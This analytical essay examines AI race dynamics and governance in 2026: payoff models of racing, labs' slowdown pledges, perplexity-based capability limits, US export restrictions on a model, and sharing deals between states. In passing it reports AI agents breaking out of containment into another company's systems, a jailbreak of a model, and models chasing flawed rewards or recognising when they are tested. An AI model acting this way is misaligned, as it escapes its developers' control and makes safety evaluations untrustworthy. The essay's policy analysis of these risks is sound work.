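Suppose AGI costs 100 billion dollars to deploy, has a 90% chance of being safe and would cost each player two trillion if it went wrong, and the winner takes everything. Each player prefers to lead once AGI is worth 111 billion. But the leader can expect to come out ahead only if AGI is worth at least 333 billion, and the two players together can expect a net gain only if it is worth at least 556 billion. Between 111 and 333 billion, a player deploys AGI even though it expects to lose money, because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the disaster would cost twice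 as much, the upper edge of the region rises to 556 billion, while the lower edge stays at 111 billion.

In the older model, a worse disaster makes teams more careful. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster, so enmity falls as the disaster gets worse. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −900, enmity is 0.1, and five teams with μ at 1 all take full precautions.

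The two models disagree because Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's precautions change the chance of a disaster, while Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy at the same risk. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to race at all, and cooperation can last if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of being first. Whether fear restrains a developer therefore depends on whether it thinks its caution would prevent a disaster or only change who causes it. For accidents in training, Armstrong and colleagues' assumption looks more realistic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI could have prevented this by containing them better.

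Both models support sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% would raise the threshold for racing to 556 billion, at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players combined. If rivals only half believed the promise, they would treat it as 20%, and the threshold would rise only to 185 billion. Here too, a half-believed promise provides much less than half the benefit.

Tan also shows how good intentions can make the race worse. Suppose a developer believes that its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. It then thinks that deploying first cuts the chance of losing two trillion dollars by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 100 billion dollars, as much as deployment costs, so the developer would deploy even if its AGI were otherwise worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows as the feared disaster gets worse, and two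 developers can each believe that they are the safer one. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as executives who have justified their work this way.

Tan also suggests requiring developers to deposit money before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one player to remove the problem completely, or four trillion dollars in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

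In Tan's model, a limited disaster does not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. This prediction has already been partly tested. The Hugging Face break-in was one of Amodei's two stated reasons for wanting to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed some training. These delays lasted weeks or months, so they are evidence that a warning can slow developers briefly, but not that it can end the race.

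### Would one developer stop and help another?

OpenAI's Charter contains a more drastic promise, to stop competing with a responsible rival that is close to AGI and start helping it. If everyone believed this, it could reduce the danger, because there would be one fewer team competing and the leader would be further ahead of the others, which would give it more time for precautions.

When many teams are racing, one team's withdrawal lowers the risk only a little. With μ and enmity both at 1 and no knowledge of abilities, the risk is 80% with five teams, 75% with four, 67% with three, 50% with two and zero with one. The promise would be far more valuable if every developer made it.

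OpenAI's promise could even encourage racing at first. Being the first developer to get close to AGI would be worth more if that developer gained OpenAI's researchers and chips and no longer had to compete with OpenAI.

The vague trigger is a more serious weakness. OpenAI would have to agree that its rival had good values, was probably within two years of AGI, and was ahead of OpenAI. If rivals put the chances of OpenAI agreeing on these points at 60%, 60% and 50%, and treat them as independent, they would expect OpenAI to step aside 18% of the time. An 18% chance of going from five teams to four would lower the risk by about one percentage point.

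These judgements would also be hardest to make in a close race, when the promise matters most. If OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they were within two years of AGI, each could sincerely conclude that the other should stop. Neither can see the other's unreleased models, and a developer that wanted help would have reason to exaggerate its progress. To make the promise credible, OpenAI would need to agree in advance to a measurable trigger and to let someone else decide when a rival had met it. Competition lawyers might object to one leading company withdrawing from a market to help another.

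### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, leading developers began to say publicly that the industry should slow down. *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* (Ghaffary and Metz) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, but that some might not agree. In July, more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development.

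On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not other developers did.

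The two chief executives disagreed about whether to wait for the government. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei argued that companies could not coordinate some kinds of slowdown without the government's help. Altman replied that they did not need an exemption to begin, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), although OpenAI had reportedly asked legislators whether a joint pause would be legal. Altman is right that a company can slow down or improve its safety work alone. But a race is dangerous because a company that slows down alone may lose, and an agreement to prevent that can raise antitrust problems. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to develop safety standards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is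 not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Altman also wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. A month later he reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind Anthropic and others while waiting for everyone to coordinate. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which cited two people familiar with the meeting.

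The two statements fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but nobody wants to do it alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use such a game, described mainly for states, to illustrate the usual case for racing. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a company would race even if it fully believed a rival's promise to hold back.

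They reject this picture because it leaves out how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that risk halves the value of racing, to 2 for racing alone and 1 if both race. Holding back is then the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Both could still race out of mistrust, but a credible promise could now stop them. If Altman sees the race this way, his remark to staff does not contradict his public support for pacing, but it does suggest that OpenAI doesn't yet trust its competitors enough to hold back much.

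Both companies have nevertheless accepted some delay. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and safety work were not ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and was continuing small-scale research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

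Anthropic is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model to improve the next generation for 14 days after training ends. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes the wait 60 to 90 days. If a developer trained a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep it from using its newest model to improve the next generation about 8% of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so half the time. The law would therefore slow the research feedback loop much more than Anthropic's rule.

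Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one in the lead, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. An equal slowdown for everyone would preserve Anthropic's lead. But the proposed waiting period for models that significantly advance the frontier would slow leaders such as Anthropic more than distant followers. Not all other developers have slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

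### OpenAI's common limits and Kaplan's reply

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to measure such a limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct token a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, and better models score lower. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could monitor their models well enough. He expected AI to help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), but did not say where the first limit should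 be.

Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI increasingly had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They also said they wanted many companies to succeed rather than one to win everything. A rival that believed this would have less reason to fear OpenAI, but the statement does not commit OpenAI to share anything.

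OpenAI published its perplexity figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki admitting that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the 2013 model, such openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the competitors are to each other and how much ability matters. But without it, nobody could check whether companies were keeping to a common limit.

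On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures too, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable without changing its perplexity. The table uses numbers from ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

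| OpenAI model | Training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. He added that limiting the first stage of training would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models misbehaved less than its smaller ones, though he cautioned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

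OpenAI had proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which narrows the disagreement. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the companies and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. His list is harder to cheat but also harder for companies to agree on, because it gives them more to argue about. Even a perfect measure would need someone to enforce the limit, and neither company can make Google or Meta accept one.

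Better monitoring could also create a new danger near the end of the race. Tan argues that reliable checks would calm developers as long as they showed that AGI was far off. But once they showed that one developer was about to succeed, a rival that expected to lose everything might rush to release an unsafe system first. Tan's solution is to guarantee, before that point, that the loser will get a share of the prize. Neither Amodei's principles for legislation nor OpenAI's proposal for common limits includes such a guarantee.

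## How states compete, restrict and offer to share

A developer can share a model only if its government allows it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it switched the model off for customers everywhere because of an order from the American government.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it cut off access for both groups.

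The department's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that this had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other models on sale could find them without a jailbreak. It complied anyway. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence.

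The department used an "is informed" letter to avoid public consultation. Such a letter tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

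It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users never see its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. However, the rules on releases to foreigners exempt finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. Handing over the weights would more clearly be an export, so a government could more easily stop a developer from placing a copy of its model abroad than from answering foreigners' questions.

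One company challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later the department withdrew it, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two sides had worked on Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Foreign customers had no part in negotiating the terms of the model's return.

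### What losing access would cost Britain

Britain spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington put its chances at zero. The British government later began an urgent review of what the country would lose if the United States blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials were to estimate the economic damage and cybersecurity risks within weeks, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a *Financial Times* report.

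The cost depends on how much better the blocked model is than the next best one, because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout. Suppose a new model makes Britain's economy, which produces about three trillion pounds a year, 0.5% more productive than the best alternative would. Losing it would cost about 780 million pounds over 19 days, or 15 billion over a year. The real cost in June was probably much lower, because businesses had only had Fable 5 for three days.

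Britain has set aside 1.1 billion pounds for AI hardware and 500 million for a fund to build its own capabilities. That is about what two such interruptions would cost in the example, and a tiny fraction of the 895 billion dollars Anthropic has committed to spend. Britain could therefore afford a useful backup model, but not one at the frontier. A parliamentary committee concluded in July that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology (eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). In October the government's science advisers recommended exploring a publicly governed British model while keeping access to the best foreign ones (Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026)).

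Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging, because Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. A government will hesitate to cut off its own citizens often. But if developers start checking their customers' nationality, the next order could affect foreigners alone. Martin also warned that Washington could use access to AI as leverage.

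Researchers at the University of Surrey compare AI with satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own system because the United States might have denied them GPS. The researchers expect unexplained restrictions on AI to cause the same costly duplication, even among allies, and want governments to guarantee one another access. If they are right, a government that restricts its models to protect a lead will create more competitors.

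### A check on monopoly and a possible monopolist

A government is the only actor that can reliably stop a company from monopolising AI. It can use competition law and safety rules, or order the company to stop. The White House Accord of September is a gentler check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under a timetable agreed on 3 December, the six companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

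The same government could also monopolise AI itself. It could use export controls to decide which foreigners may use a model, as it did in June. It is also gaining influence over which Americans get new models first. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order from early June means developers can choose to show the government their most capable models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models this covers. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models, which developers had previously decided. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing to become trusted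 partners under rules that nobody outside the administration understands.

A government could also buy exclusive use of a model. Replacing all of Anthropic's revenue at its November rate would cost $81 billion a year, less than a tenth of US military spending. The company would keep its shareholders and board, and could sincerely say it still wanted to share its models, but the contract would forbid sharing them. Employees and rival companies would probably find out about such a deal, and other customers would protest. All these groups could do less about a national project that took over the leading developers entirely.

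### One Western project or several

Forethought examined that possibility in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western developers into one project would end the race among them, which might leave more time for safety. The project could pool their chips and researchers, and might increase the West's lead over China. It could also be easier to guard, since intelligence agencies would have only one organisation to protect.

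Each of these benefits might not happen. The merged project might move more slowly without competitors or get stuck in bureaucracy. China might see it as a bid for military dominance and race harder, or try harder to steal the weights. In the race model from the previous section, cutting five teams to two would still reduce accidents unless enmity rose by more than a factor of two and a half, but the disasters in that model do not include dictatorship.

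Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With several developers, an official who wanted to misuse AI would need help from several companies, and a company's opponents could get comparable models from another company. A single project closely tied to the government would remove both protections. Forethought was very unsure of the overall balance but tentatively guessed that centralising would be a mistake. That seems right for a government whose courts and legislature might not keep up with the project. The argument for merging would be stronger if several branches of government, or several countries, had to approve how the project used its models. But this would also slow the project, which would then lose part of the lead that was one of the reasons for merging.

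### China's offers and their limits

China has made the most ambitious official offer to share AI. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the agreement's aims include making AI safe, fair and useful to all humanity. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

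China's president, Xi Jinping, also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If these were split evenly among only the other 28 founders, each would get about 36 places a year. That could help a small country's civil service, but it would not give it any right to China's next model.

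The open weights that Chinese developers publish are worth much more to other countries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Japan's largest language model, Rakuten AI 3.0, is based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's national model on Alibaba's Qwen. The companies release weights largely for commercial reasons, but Beijing's motives are more strategic. American export controls limit China's access to chips, but open models can spread without a licence, improve through the work of others and make foreign developers depend on Chinese technology. The article adds that an organisation like WAICO could ration these models as well as spread them.

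Xi told the Shanghai conference that the world must "encourage open source", but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

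On 16 October China published draft export controls that cover 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's top ten models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size threshold. However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry promised immediate clearance for open-source releases once a developer files the paperwork, but an analyst whom Shivam cites found it unclear how this would work.

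The controls were still a proposal in early December, but exporters already have to register the technologies on the list (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)). Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot have weakened the hacking abilities of their newest models. The Chinese government, like the developers, may therefore become less willing to share as Chinese models get closer to the lead.

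### What the United States offers its allies

The United States has mostly offered to sell its AI to other countries. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House promised to export the whole range of American AI, from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American alliance. One aim was to keep those countries from relying on China. In June 2026 the same administration cut off every ally's access to Fable 5 and reportedly refused to make an exception for Britain.

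The dispute over testing followed a similar course. Britain's AI Security Institute used to test many American models before release. In September the administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American officials had judged them secure. The institute regained early access in October after British ministers lobbied for it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how long the renewed access would last. He said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

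| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main offer to other countries | Chips and use of the best closed models | Open weights, training and membership of WAICO |
| Who can use it | Allies and paying customers | Anyone with enough chips |
| What the government could withdraw | Access to current and future models | Future weights, and use of models that run in China |
| What other countries would keep | Chips they already own | Weights they have already downloaded |

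American models are better, but China's offer is harder to take back. A country that wants both quality and security could use American models for daily work and keep a Chinese one in reserve. It would then have to check the Chinese model for hidden faults, which is difficult even with access to the weights.

### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

Neither the United States nor China has promised the other a share of what it builds. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the two countries could agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

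A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them give the same amount on average. The guarantee is better only if the first part of the resources is worth more to a state than the last, as it would be for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich. Suppose a state values a fraction s of the world's resources at s^a, with everything worth 1. If a is 0.5, the state needs four times the resources to be twice as well off. The guaranteed 20% is then worth 0.45, while the 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20.

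A state that thinks it is more likely to win will want a larger share. It refuses a share s if its chance of winning is higher than s^a.

| Resources a state needs to be twice as well off | Refuses a sure 20% if its chance of winning is above | Refuses a sure 50% if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much (a = 1) | 20% | 50% |
| Four times as much (a = 0.5) | 45% | 71% |
| 32 times as much (a = 0.2) | 72% | 87% |

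Under the assumptions in the middle row, a leader that is 80% sure of winning would refuse to split the world equally but would accept 64%, because 0.64^0.5 is 0.8. If its rival agrees and puts its own chance at 20%, the rival would accept as little as 4%. Both would then accept any division that gives the leader between 64% and 96%, so a confident leader could still reach an agreement, though not an equal one.

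Agreeing on shares is hardest when both sides are confident of winning. If each thinks it has an 80% chance and so demands 64% of the world, the demands can't both be met because they total 128%. Both could be this confident if the United States trusted its chips, China trusted its factories, and neither could see the other's secret projects.

The danger of racing could still persuade them to share. If both believed that a race had a 25% chance of ending in a disaster that left them with nothing, and that an agreement would prevent it, each would put its chance of winning safely at 60% and accept a 36% share. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that cooperation might make the world so much richer that a smaller share would be worth more than everything a winner could seize. If it doubled the total, each side would need only 18%. This argument works better for medicine and income than for military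 power, because a government that fears its rival's army gains nothing when both armies double.

Whoever won would also have little reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will make treaties easier to enforce, for instance through surveillance that verifies a state's compliance without exposing its other secrets. But those tools might arrive only after one side had won.

### Deterrence by sabotage

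A state that does not trust such a promise could threaten to stop its rival from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and then, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. The prospect of sabotage would deter any state from trying. They think something like this deterrence already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

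Nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable and retaliation can follow it. Sabotage has to come before the rival wins, so a state would have to know how close the rival's AI was to a decisive advantage. Suppose the chance of a real bid for dominance in a given year is 5%, and spies would raise the alarm in 80% of years with a real bid and 10% of years without one. Only about 30% of alarms would be real. A state that sabotaged its rival after every alarm would usually hit an ordinary research project, but one that waited for certainty might act too late, especially if the research feedback loop took only months and needed no new data centres.

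The threat of sabotage could still help bring about a sharing agreement. In the middle row of the table, a leader that is 80% sure of winning demands 64% of the world. If it expects sabotage to cut its chance to 50%, it would accept 25%. But the threat must stop once the leader agrees, or the leader gains nothing by signing. Each side would therefore have to say in advance what it would attack and what it would leave alone.

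### Inspection and a joint project

An international inspectorate like the one Altman favours would leave states with less to guess about one another. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what they are running and how capable the resulting models are. Chips are the easiest to track, because few factories make them and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Software is much harder. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only about 3 × 10^24 in two years. An inspectorate that kept using the threshold in China's draft rules would soon miss models as capable as those it was designed to catch.

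Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to admit inspectors, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee its members use of the best models if they opened their data centres to inspection. This would suit Britain or Brazil, but it would do less for the United States and China, which already have strong models and would mainly want to protect their secrets from inspectors. President Trump has also rejected calls from technology executives for a coordinated global approach, according to NDTV Profit.

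A joint project like Hassabis's would give its members a share of the models from the start, so they would not need to trust a winner's promise to share. But they would have to check that no member was secretly building a rival model with what its scientists had learned, and that the host country was not using the joint model without the others. They could divide the keys to the weights among several governments, and keep copies in several countries so that no single host could cut off the rest. These copies would also be where the project was most vulnerable to theft, since each would need to be protected as well as the best-guarded one.

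An offer to share could make a hidden data centre less dangerous, though it wouldn't help inspectors find it, because a state that expects to share in the results has less to lose if its rival gets ahead. But a government that hid a data centre from inspectors would probably break its promise to share too. The offer therefore helps most if the other side receives something before the race ends that the winner can't take back. If British officials had held a working copy of Fable 5 on 12 June, they could have kept using it. Washington might accept the risk of giving Britain a copy, but it would be far less willing to give one to China, where such a guarantee would do the most to reduce the pressure to race.
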